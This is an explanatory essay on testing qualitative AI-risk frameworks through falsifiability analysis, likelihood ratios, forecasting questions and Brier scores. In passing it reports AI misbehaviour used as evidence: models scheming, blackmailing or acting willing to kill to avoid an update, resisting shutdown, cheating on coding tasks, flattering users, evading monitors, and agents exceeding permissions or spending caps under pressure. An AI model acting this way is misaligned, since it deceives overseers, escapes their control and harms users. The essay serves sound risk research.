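# How to validate qualitative AI risk-scenario frameworks through forecasts, worst-case write-ups and pilot tests

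## What a scenario-based risk framework claims

A scenario-based risk framework describes in words how AI systems could cause serious harm, including which conditions must occur together, in what order, and with what warning signs. Developers and outside evaluators use such frameworks to decide what to test for and when to hold a system back. Many contain no numbers, and a reader can find one persuasive without being able to say what would show it to be wrong. Validating a framework means finding out whether its claims hold, or at least whether they could fail. The three main ways to try are to turn the claims into forecasts and score them, to write out a severe failure step by step and see whether the framework accounts for it, and to run a small trial of the framework or of one causal link in it. What these methods can show depends on what the framework claims, which is often less clear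 than it seems.

### Scenarios, frameworks, forecasts and risk estimates

A *scenario* is a description of one possible course of events, with causes and consequences. A well-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a story with specific dates in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030.

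A *scenario framework* is a set of concepts and causal claims for generating and sorting scenarios. "Serious harm requires means, motive and opportunity" is a framework. Anyone can use it to invent scenarios and rule some out, though it doesn't describe a particular course of events.

A *forecast* gives the probability of a defined event, usually by a certain date, such as a 10% chance that an AI agent causes a billion dollars of damage by 2030. The event doesn't have to be harmful. A *risk estimate* is always about harm, and gives both the likelihood and the severity of a scenario.

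In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to AI and uses the term *risk modelling* for scenario building and risk estimation done together. (*Threat modelling* is risk modelling for cases where an adversary intends the harm.) It argues that estimates made without scenarios leave gaps, often because people measure what is easy to measure, and that decision makers need estimates to trade one risk against another.

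The four things also go wrong in different ways. A detailed scenario is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, since every added detail lowers the chance that the whole comes true. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, all ten will be right about 11% of the time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accepted this trade-off. The team tried to get the main points right and filled in the rest knowing that many specifics were unlikely. For instance, they gave the story's AIs one particular set of goals, to which Lifland recalled assigning perhaps 10% or 20%. The date needs similar care because, according to a later note from the team, 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and their medians were somewhat later. A critic who treats the story as one forecast will therefore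 quickly find it false and learn little.

### Preparing and predicting

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios for the US military at the RAND Corporation, in the form of stories that people living in the future might tell. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) follows the usual account, which traces the corporate method to his later work with Wiener at the Hudson Institute. The oil company Shell began experimenting with the method in 1971 because its existing planning system assumed that the future would resemble the past.

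After a decade running Shell's business environment division, Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that managers come to rely on forecasts because they are reasonably accurate most of the time, but that forecasts fail at exactly the turning points that make a strategy obsolete. He reproduced a respected oil company's 1978 projection of world oil demand. By 1984, actual demand was far outside the projected range. He recommended building uncertainty into planning instead of looking for better forecasters.

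Forecasters accept being judged on whether their predictions come true, but scenario planners do not. Shell describes its scenarios as "absolutely not predictions" and offers them as an aid to better decisions. Scenarios can also fail to improve decisions. An early set of four that Shell's planners presented to top management was internally consistent and covered a wide range of futures, but according to Wack, who ran the exercise, it led to no strategic thinking or action. The usual example of success is that Shell's management was ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. This example covers one company and one crisis and comes from an article by Wack himself, and the evidence for scenario planning has stayed mostly anecdotal since.

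AI researchers turned to scenarios partly because forecasts had disappointed them. The research group Convergence Analysis cited two forecasting exercises. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of a different set of AI questions, was more favorable to Metaculus but also found that AI questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought subject experts together with "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. After months of debate, the two groups still disagreed about the risk of human extinction from AI, which the experts put much higher. Convergence Analysis concluded that AI governance needs scenarios alongside forecasts, partly to work out which questions are worth forecasting.

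*AI 2027* breaks with the planners' tradition. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so anyone can grade its dated claims against events. Most sets of AI scenarios follow the older tradition. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), for example, built its set from nine yes-or-no parameters, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into roughly ten types, and described the result as "not predictive".

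The label "not predictive" covers the scenarios but not the causal claims that the team used to choose them. For example, the team discarded as unrealistic an escalating US–China AI race without automated AI research, which implies that the race won't escalate unless AI research is automated. The team defined the race as huge government projects on each side and automated research as the threefold speed-up, so a newspaper reader could check both. If the projects came first, the framework would be wrong on that point.

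### Five kinds of claim

From here on, the example is a simple framework in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) causes serious harm only where means, motive and opportunity are all present. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives usable definitions. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards.

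The idea is much older than AI. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces its version to psychological and criminological theories in which harmful conduct requires motivation, capability and weak control together. Britain's National Protective Security Authority gives employers similar advice about disloyal staff. It treats capability, opportunity and motivation as necessary precursors of malign behaviour, according to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026).

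People can derive at least five kinds of claim from this sentence about means, motive and opportunity, though some need an added assumption.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the conditions are jointly necessary | No agent causes serious harm while lacking means, motive or opportunity | One confirmed case of serious harm by an agent that lacked one of them |
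| Sequence: one event precedes another | Attempts that fail for want of means appear before any attempt that succeeds | A first serious harm with no earlier failed attempts, although people were looking for them |
| Comparison: system A is riskier than system B | Of two agents with equal motive and opportunity, the one with greater means is riskier | The agent with lesser means causes serious harm more often in comparable use, by more than chance would explain |
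| Completeness: the list of failure types is complete | Every route to serious harm by an agent fits the listed types of means, motive and opportunity | A serious harm, or a credible route to one, that fits no type on the list |
| Usefulness: the framework improves decisions | Reviewers who work through the three conditions make better deployment decisions | A fair trial in which reviewers without the framework decide equally well or better |

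The necessity claim looks the strongest, but it is also the easiest to make unfalsifiable by accident. Suppose an agent misreads an instruction and wipes a hospital's records. The harm is serious, but the agent had nothing resembling a motive. A defender of the framework can accept the counterexample or restrict the claim to deliberate harm, which is reasonable if the restriction is set beforehand. But if the defender stretches "motive" to cover whatever tendency produced the act, no case could count against the claim.

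Huang and colleagues score each model on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring. They multiply the three scores, which treats each factor as necessary, because a zero on any one makes the product zero. They then compare the product with failures in simulated scenarios, but they count a failure only when the agent both completes the harmful objective and gets past the monitor. This makes evasion necessary by definition, so the result bears on the comparison claim but cannot show that serious harm in the world requires evasion, however well the scores track the failures.

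Systems are harder to compare when they differ in more than one respect. Suppose agent A scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 for means, motive and opportunity, and agent B scores 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 (the numbers are invented). If we multiply the scores, B is riskier, with 0.10 to A's 0.08. If we average them, A is riskier, with 0.50 to B's 0.47. Nothing in the verbal framework favors either rule. Multiplication reflects the idea that all three factors are necessary, but so would taking the lowest score. Anyone who ranks such systems therefore has to add a rule for combining the scores, and a failed ranking might refute only that rule. Rankings can still be informative, because they can capture differences that a framework based on capability alone would miss. For example, Huang and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capabilities but that Gemini fails considerably more often, which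 they attribute to evasion of monitoring.

Three conditions can all be necessary for an outcome and still arrive at the same time, so a sequence claim needs a separate reason to expect an order, for example that agents will try things clumsily before they can do them well. A sequence claim can be right even if everything happens later than predicted. *AI 2027* puts the automation of coding before the automation of research as a whole, and superintelligence after both. Events could still follow that order even if they don't happen until 2035.

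One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of completeness, which no number of confirmations can prove. The counterexample need not be an accident that has already happened, because a comparison with somebody else's list can supply one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* compares a worked case about scheming AI at a company called RobotCorp with the British guidance on insiders. Two routes were missing from the case: an AI exerting a malign influence on human employees, and an AI opening the company's systems to some other malign actor. The case also had little on motivation. Broad categories make a list harder to refute in this way, but also less specific. The capability list of Huang and colleagues has three entries: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and "autonomy", which could cover nearly anything an agent does by itself.

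Usefulness is separate from truth. A checklist with a false premise might still improve decisions because it makes a reviewer look at the safeguards, while a true framework might not help its readers decide anything, as Shell's managers found with their first four scenarios. Usefulness is the one claim on the list that traditional scenario planners willingly make, and a good forecasting record would do little to establish it.

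### Threat scenarios in developers' safety frameworks

Companies now make public commitments that rest on claims like these. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve developers published *safety frameworks*, company policies for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

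A safety framework typically names a capability that should trigger safeguards, and a threat scenario connects that capability to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from Meta's framework that starts with an outcome, the automated compromise of a well-defended corporate network. In the scenario for that outcome, an AI system infiltrates the network, moves through it, finds sensitive data and steals it. One example of an enabling capability is reliably solving complex hacking exercises at a professional's level. A test can establish whether a model solves the exercises, but the framework also relies on the causal claim that solving them has much to do with taking over a defended network. If that claim is wrong, the company is monitoring the wrong capability.

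In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve safety frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31% and the other ten between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. The assessors found only one risk model set out in the frameworks, xAI's five-step account of how someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk models. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but not of the routes that lead to them.

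The completeness claim has the weakest support. No developer scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, or on using the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) to update its risk models. Anthropic had committed, for some models, to making a compelling case that it had mapped "the most likely and consequential threat models". This is at least close to a completeness claim, and an outsider would need to see the map to dispute it.

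The assessors scored the published documents at face value. A developer may keep detailed risk models private, and there are obvious reasons to do so when they concern weapons. The assessors also gave credit for the presence of a commitment, not its quality, so xAI's five steps earned their marks whether or not they are the right five. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they used, so the scores are becoming outdated. Still, publishing the reasoning helps anyone who wants to validate these policies from outside. A biologist can dispute xAI's five steps one at a time. If a company publishes only the threshold, the biologist can ask whether a model has crossed it but can't examine the company's reasons for thinking that crossing it would matter.

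## When a claim about AI risk can fail

A biologist who disputes one of xAI's five steps still needs an observation that could settle the dispute. Calling a claim about AI risk "falsifiable" can mean at least three things. A claim is *falsifiable in principle* if some possible observation would contradict it. It is *testable in practice* if someone can make a relevant observation before the harm happens. It is *testable against a rival* if the claim and a named alternative lead us to expect different observations.

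The claim that a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with goals its developers didn't intend) would kill everyone is much harder to test than the claim that AI agents exceed their permissions more often under deadline pressure.

### Two claims compared

The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone is falsifiable in principle. It would be false if somebody built such a system and people lived alongside it for a century. We would need an independent way to tell that the system was misaligned, because otherwise a defender of the claim could call any AI that spared us aligned. In practice, nobody can run this test safely, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. Researchers can test the claim early only by adding premises about how goals form in training and checking those premises on present models. Even these checks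 can't distinguish the claim from some rivals, such as the view that a misaligned superintelligence would seize control but keep humans alive, because both fit the same history up to the takeover.

A researcher can easily test the deadline claim by giving agents the same tasks with and without a deadline and counting the rule violations. The result is harder to interpret because several explanations could fit it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) includes deadlines among the pressures that may lead agents to put the task ahead of safety rules. It also gives a more common explanation, that agents break rules because they lack the capability to do better. More violations under a deadline would fit both explanations, but the direction of the errors might separate them. An agent that lacks capability should sometimes err by being too cautious, while one that puts the task first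 should err mostly in ways that help complete it.

Setbacks may also matter more than deadlines. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks they could complete with low-privilege tools. Six picked a more powerful tool than necessary more than 30% of the time, and many shifted toward powerful tools after something failed. Since tight deadlines and failures tend to occur together, an experimenter has to vary them separately. Pressure of any kind might also have the same effect as a deadline. *PropensityBench* (2025) has a design that could check this, since it includes time pressure, five other kinds of pressure such as lost revenue, and neutral messages for comparison.

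A result on a related question can easily be mistaken for confirmation of a claim. In one experiment in *EAIR* (2026), agents from ten models dealt with a simulated customer under mild or strong pressure to meet performance targets. The agents violated a spending cap in 21 of 30 episodes under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure. But the strong condition changed the prompt's wording, the consequences on a dashboard and the manager's warnings all at once, and the pressure came from targets, not from a deadline. The sample was also small. If the episodes were independent and pressure made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in ten.

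### How much an observation counts

Most observations make a claim more or less likely without contradicting it outright. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much an observation shifts the odds between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds.

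Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.9 if a framework is right and 0.3 if its rival is right, and we start at even odds.

| Result | Probability if the framework is right | Probability if the rival is right | Likelihood ratio | Framework's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We see it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| We don't see it | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 | 12.5% |

Because the observation is nearly certain under the framework, failing to see it would weaken the framework more than seeing it would support it. If the observation had a probability of 0.5 under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and we would learn nothing about which hypothesis is correct, however dramatic the event.

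At even odds, the overall chance of seeing the observation is 60%. The average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5% = 50%, the same as the starting probability. In general, anyone who would become more confident after one result must become less confident after the other, so they can't consistently treat every outcome as support.

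A skeptic who initially gave the framework a 1% probability would move only to about 3% after the same observation. A claim with no date can also become less credible without being decisively refuted. If it implies a 5% chance of some event each year and the rival implies none, each year without the event multiplies the claim's odds relative to the rival by 0.95, so the odds halve after about fourteen such years.

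This assumes that somebody has supplied the 0.9 and the 0.3. Verbal frameworks rarely include such numbers, so people can dispute what the frameworks predicted.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nothing could refute the theory behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the matter, since by their own account critics say their work will destroy the world.

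1. The book's thesis concerns existing methods. AIs trained much as today's are will acquire preferences alien to ours, and once they are powerful enough they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
2. A thesis about existing methods needs support from existing models. (Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence.)
3. The misbehavior that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as support fits human drives better than alien ones.
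4. Yudkowsky and Soares discount the evidence on the other side, which is that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone.
5. They foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers could make them friendly, and afterwards maintained that their theory had been compatible with both.
6. The theory therefore explains events only after they happen. With no testable predictions about systems before superintelligence, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

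The fourth point is hard to reconcile with the last, because a theory can't be both refuted and impossible to refute. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would "most naturally predict" AIs caught plotting. If so, it does make a prediction about present systems, and that prediction is doing badly. Perhaps they mean that the natural version of the theory fails and its defenders retreat to a version that predicts nothing. To show that, they would have to compare what Yudkowsky and Soares said before and after, but the essay quotes none of the pair's earlier writing.

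Yudkowsky and Soares propose a test on current models in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement. They reason that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives would behave alike in ordinary use, so we should look at edge cases. They list six. An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and attempted blackmail. In a hypothetical scenario built by Anthropic, nine of ten models were willing, or at least acted willing, to kill a person to avoid an update. The other four are Grok's antisemitism, ChatGPT's flattery, cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion or suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look like what the "alien drives" theory predicts, in contrast to the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice.

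Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human. Hitler, they point out, was a real person.

Both sides can be right about the list because they are comparing the theory with different rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of such a list is 0.8 if AIs have alien drives, 0.2 if they are easy to make nice, and 0.9 if they have human drives. The list then quadruples the odds that AIs have alien drives rather than being easy to make nice, but slightly lowers the odds that they have alien drives rather than human ones.

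The supplement also describes behavior that is harder to call human. Conversations between language models can drift into gibberish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on the forum LessWrong, adds GPT-4o's fixation on spirals. S.K. also doubts that human drives would be very reassuring, because aligning AIs that had them might be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. So even if the human-drives reading is correct, it removes only one of the reasons to expect disaster.

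In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, gives a more careful version of the objection. He argues that current models deceive people and resist shutdown, but mostly to pursue recognizable goals, such as finishing the task or being helpful. He has yet to see an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue for strange long-term goals, though he still finds it quite plausible that the underlying motives are alien.

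**Good behavior as evidence.** Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Developers train a model until it says friendly things, so its friendly words are weak evidence of what drives it. Carlsmith objects that people worried about alignment often count bad behavior as evidence and ignore good behavior.

Bad behavior can legitimately count for more than good behavior. Suppose a friendly response has a probability of 0.99 if it is easy to make AIs nice, and 0.95 if their drives are alien but training has taught them to behave well. One friendly response then lowers the odds of alien drives by only about 4%, while one bad response multiplies them by five. Friendly responses still count, and with these invented figures about forty independent ones would cancel out one bad one. Millions of routine chats resemble the training data and each other, so they don't amount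 to millions of independent tests. Good behavior in unfamiliar situations is much stronger evidence, and Carlsmith's complaint holds for that evidence.

Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint with an analogy. They argue that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but that the idea is implausible without specific evidence. The cookies are not evidence either way, since a poisoner would bring them too. The plot is implausible because long experience of coworkers gives it a tiny starting probability. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs powerful enough to profit from betrayal, so the analogy assumes the low starting probability that is in dispute.

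### Three replies and what survives of them

**Endpoints can be easier to predict than paths.** A player who can't predict any of a strong chess program's moves can still be sure of losing to it. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, but no one can predict the exact moment. By the same reasoning, we might know that AI will end in disaster without knowing how or when.

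In these examples, though, we have well-tested reasons for expecting the endpoint. Chess programs have beaten people many times, and physicists have measured half-lives. A good theory of an endpoint also usually implies something about the time before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where to point a telescope next month, and a climate projection for 2100 comes with projections for 2040 and 2070. A review of the book in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open. (The others are how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.)

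The reply shows that the theory doesn't need to give dates or a detailed story. But the theory must still imply something about the years before the disaster, unless its defenders can support their predicted endpoint as well as one can in chess.

Whether a claim can be tested depends on the rival it is compared with, and if it can't be tested against that rival, the rival can't be tested against it either. Imagine a dog in a burning room. A pessimist says that the fire will spread and kill the dog, an optimist says that it will spread but the dog will be fine, and a skeptic says that it will go out. If the fire spreads, the skeptic is refuted, but the pessimist and the optimist both predicted this, so neither view can yet be tested against the other. Likewise, warnings about AI have been testable against the view that general AI was nowhere near, but much less so against the view that it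 will arrive and go well. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AIs safe by finding and fixing problems, as with cars and planes, but that expectation is also untested for systems that surpass humans.

Theories differ in how much they rule out. "The sky is green or it isn't" rules out nothing. If a vague theory gives two outcomes 0.5 each and a rival gives 0.9 to the one that occurs, the vague theory's odds against the rival fall by almost half, even though nothing has contradicted it. A theory also earns no credit for a prediction that everyone shares. In the comments on a forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one reader disputes that Yudkowsky deserves credit for predicting the sort of misbehavior we now see in AIs. Researchers had documented AIs gaming their rewards years before he wrote about the subject. A 1998 paper described a simulated cyclist that rode in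 circles because it earned rewards for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away.

When both camps give an observation the same probability, that observation can't support one over the other, and calling a view "unfalsifiable" on that basis criticizes both equally.

**A claim that is hard to test may still be true.** If nobody can test a claim, nobody can test its denial either, and untestability can't be evidence against both. Another reader in the same comments argues that some dangerous behaviors won't appear until systems are very capable. If so, we shouldn't expect to see them today, and a sound argument that they will appear still gives us some reason to expect them later.

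This is correct, but it doesn't justify much confidence. People have often predicted the end of the world from arguments that couldn't be checked beforehand, and a long argument is only as strong as its weakest premise. Untestability is therefore a reason not to be nearly certain of either doom or safety. This uncertainty may not change the decision about whether to build a superintelligence. S.K. points out that a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build one, even if the other 80% were utopia.

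Carlsmith restates the argument as three premises: current techniques produce AIs with strange drives, the outcome those drives most favor is a world that is worthless to humans, and superintelligent AIs could bring it about. Research on today's models bears mainly on the first premise. Carlsmith doubts the conclusion even if that premise is true, because an AI with strange drives could still be safe if it reliably rejected opportunities to go rogue. An experiment that settled whether current techniques produce strange drives would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

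### Measuring the right thing

A test of a claim can still lack *construct validity*, which means measuring the thing the test is named after. In 47 of the 60 episodes in *EAIR*, several agents' payments together broke the quarterly cap although each payment was individually permitted, and these are the violations in the totals above. They are real failures of coordination, but no single agent had to exceed its own permissions. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measured a different behavior, counting cases in which an agent chose a needlessly powerful tool from those available to it. Citing either result in support of the deadline claim changes what "exceeding permissions" means.

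A measurement has *predictive validity* if it forecasts an outcome that is observed separately. Suppose a company scores its agents for overreach in a simulator in January and counts real incidents until June. If the agents with the worst scores cause the most incidents, the score has predictive validity, even if it doesn't actually measure overreach. The average length of an agent's tasks might also predict incidents, because long tasks leave more room for mistakes. An accurate measure of overreach might fail to predict incidents because engineers repaired the worst agents before release.

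Huang and colleagues compared their risk scores with failures in simulated scenarios. This tests the scores' predictive validity within the simulation, but not whether they forecast failures in real use.

A framework can also help people make decisions without predicting anything. Suppose a reviewer working through means, motive and opportunity asks who could shut an agent down at 3 a.m. and finds that nobody could, so the company puts an engineer on call. If the engineer costs $100,000 a year and prevents a loss of $10 million, the expense is worthwhile if the yearly chance of that loss is above 1%. A manager who already puts the chance between 2% and 20% doesn't need a better forecast to make this decision.

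One good decision of this kind doesn't show that the framework's causal claims are true, so a company has to test those claims separately if it also relies on them to set its capability thresholds.

### Fixing failure conditions in advance

Every test relies on *auxiliary assumptions*, which must hold for the result to bear on the claim. A test of the deadline claim assumes that the deadline message reached the agent and that the logs recorded every overstep. When a prediction fails, its author can blame one of these assumptions, sometimes rightly, so it's better to check them directly. *EAIR* reports that the manager's warnings appeared 139 times under strong pressure and never under mild pressure. If the results had shown no difference between the two conditions, nobody could have blamed missing warnings.

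In the dispute over alien drives, those who expect AI to be human-like also use auxiliary assumptions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), all at Anthropic, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters from their training data, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They say that behavior extremely unlike that of any person or character in the data would count against their theory. They also expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment, not from unpredictable alien drives. These claims give critics much more to test than simply saying that bad behavior looks human.

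But models do behave in ways that no person would. Some have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and certain strings of near-nonsense can make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to bugs or limited capability, which spoil the model's portrayal of a human-like character. They may well be right, but the theory can't be tested against strange behavior if all such behavior can be explained as a bug.

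The range of characters also includes fictional AIs. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of an inhuman goal. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence *for* their theory, since stories about AI include characters with that goal.

An auxiliary assumption is more credible if it leads to predictions of its own. If limited capability causes the oddities, for example, they should fade as models improve. If they persist in much stronger models, that explanation fails. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that a model that has learned good behavior from its training data may lose it under enough further training on very hard objectives, because it can learn to bend its reasoning toward the goal. Another test would be to measure how much of the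 good behavior remains as that training increases.

He also writes that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, which makes it easy to explain almost any incident after the fact. In an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope. One person could interpret this as alien drives breaking through the training, and another as the human habit of obeying one rule while ignoring the spirit of the rest. We can't use the incident to choose between these explanations unless each person wrote down beforehand how likely this mix of behavior was.

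The remedy is to write down, before anyone sees the results, what would count as failure and what the author would then give up. For the deadline claim, the conditions might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

- **Comparison:** The agents attempt the same 1,000 tasks with and without a deadline, with the same number of tool failures.
- **Overstep:** An overstep is any action that the agent's written permissions forbid. The judges don't know which runs had a deadline.
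- **Failure:** The claim fails if the rate of oversteps with a deadline is less than five percentage points above the rate without one.
- **Excuses:** A run is invalid only if the deadline message didn't reach the agent, and someone checks this before looking at the outcome.
- **Consequence:** If the claim fails, the author withdraws it for these agents and lowers the framework's probability by an amount stated in advance.

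The limit on excuses stops the author from explaining away a failed claim afterwards. Stating the consequence of failure matters too, because otherwise the author can accept the failure and still believe the framework as strongly as before. The same principle applies to a whole scenario, though turning one into questions with clear resolution criteria takes more work.

Both sides could set similar failure conditions for the premise that AI models have alien drives. Judges who don't know which theory is being tested could classify the goals that new models pursue in unfamiliar, high-pressure tests. If nearly all of those goals are either requested or recognizably human, the odds of the premise being true would fall by a factor agreed beforehand. Its defenders may object that a capable model could hide its aims. They would have to raise that objection before the test and say how much weight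 good behavior would still carry as evidence against the premise.

An author can revise a theory after a prediction fails. For example, an author who predicted that deadlines make agents overstep may conclude that only deadlines with penalties do. That could be true, but the author needs new runs to test it, because the runs that led to the revision can't also confirm it.

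## Turning a scenario into questions that can be scored

Setting failure conditions for the deadline claim was fairly easy because it is a single claim about something an experimenter can repeat. A scenario contains dozens of claims, many of them made in passing, and its events will happen at most once. To test a scenario, an analyst has to split it into separate claims, mark the ones its conclusion depends on, and choose something observable to represent each. The analyst must then set a rule and a date for deciding each answer, collect probabilities, and score them once the answers are known.

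"Humans remain in the loop" is a good phrase to practice on because it appears in many scenarios and sounds like a single fact. In terms of means, motive and opportunity, it is a reason to think an agent lacks opportunity. Suppose that in one scenario a bank lets an AI agent send payments, and nothing terrible happens because humans remain in the loop.

### Splitting the phrase

An *atomic claim* is the smallest statement in a scenario that can be disputed on its own. If a reader could accept one part of a statement while rejecting another, the statement needs splitting again. "Humans remain in the loop" fails this test at once, since a reader might agree that somebody signs off on every payment and doubt that this person could stop one. It contains at least five claims:

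1. A person has a place in the chain of decisions.
2. This person gets the information needed to judge the decision.
3. There is enough time to step in before the decision takes effect.
4. The person is allowed to say no.
5. Saying no changes what happens.

Splitting a scenario into claims has no natural end. For example, "the information needed" could become a separate claim for each item in the payment file. It makes sense to stop when another split wouldn't change what anyone would look for or how confident they would be.

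The analyst can find the claims that matter by supposing that each one is false and asking whether the conclusion still holds. The scenario could be wrong about the bank's size or the year without much effect on the conclusion. All five claims have to hold if the conclusion is that a person would stop a harmful payment, but the last claim hardly matters if the conclusion is only that the bank could hold somebody responsible afterwards. Forecasters call a claim or question a *crux* if its answer would change someone's mind about the conclusion.

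Most of these claims can't be observed directly, so the analyst needs a *proxy*, an observable fact that should hold if the claim is true.

| Claim | Possible proxy | How the proxy could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person has a place in the chain | Share of payments above $100,000 with a named reviewer's approval | One reviewer may approve hundreds an hour |
| The person gets the information | Share of approvals for which the reviewer can tell an auditor who got the money and why | The reviewer may be repeating a summary that the agent wrote |
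| There is enough time | Share of payments that the system holds for at least ten minutes | Ten minutes is plenty for one payment but not for forty at once |
| The person may say no | Share of refusals that managers overturn | Reviewers who expect to lose may stop refusing |
| Saying no changes what happens | Share of refused payments that reach the same payee anyway | The money may go to another account with the same owner |

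### Writing the question and collecting answers

*Resolution criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes a "clairvoyance test" for them, which a question passes if a real clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails the test, and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

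For the fifth claim, the question might be: "Of the payments above $100,000 that reviewers at this bank refuse between January 1 and June 30, 2027, will at least 2% reach the same payee within 30 days without a new human approval?" Under the criteria, the bank's auditors would decide the answer from the payment logs by September 30. Several smaller payments that add up to the refused sum would count, and the question would be void if reviewers refused fewer than 200 payments. The threshold needs some thought because we would learn little from 50%, where the answer would almost certainly be no, or from 0.01%, where a single case would probably make it yes.

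The analyst then asks several people, separately at first, for three probabilities: that this indicator occurs, that the outcome of interest occurs if the indicator does, and that the outcome occurs if the indicator doesn't. The outcome might be that the bank loses over $10 million through its agent's payments by the end of 2028.

People find conditional probabilities hard. Someone might give the loss a 10% chance, the indicator a 50% chance, and the loss a 30% chance if the indicator occurs. Those last two numbers imply at least a 15% chance of a loss. According to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), even practiced forecasters often made this mistake at first in surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The survey software prompted them to revise such answers. Molly Hickman (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to leave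 the inconsistency in, arguing that if thinking about an indicator changed your forecast of the outcome, the indicator was informative. That is reasonable for finding out what someone believes, but in a test of a framework the final numbers should be consistent. Otherwise the framework's author can later pick whichever number turned out better.

### Scoring the answers

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result across all questions, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a forecaster gives one event 70% and another 20%, and only the first happens, the squared errors are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.065. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

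Forecasters can't expect to improve their score by misreporting their beliefs. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p. An honest forecaster should still expect an error of p(1 − p) because the outcome is uncertain.

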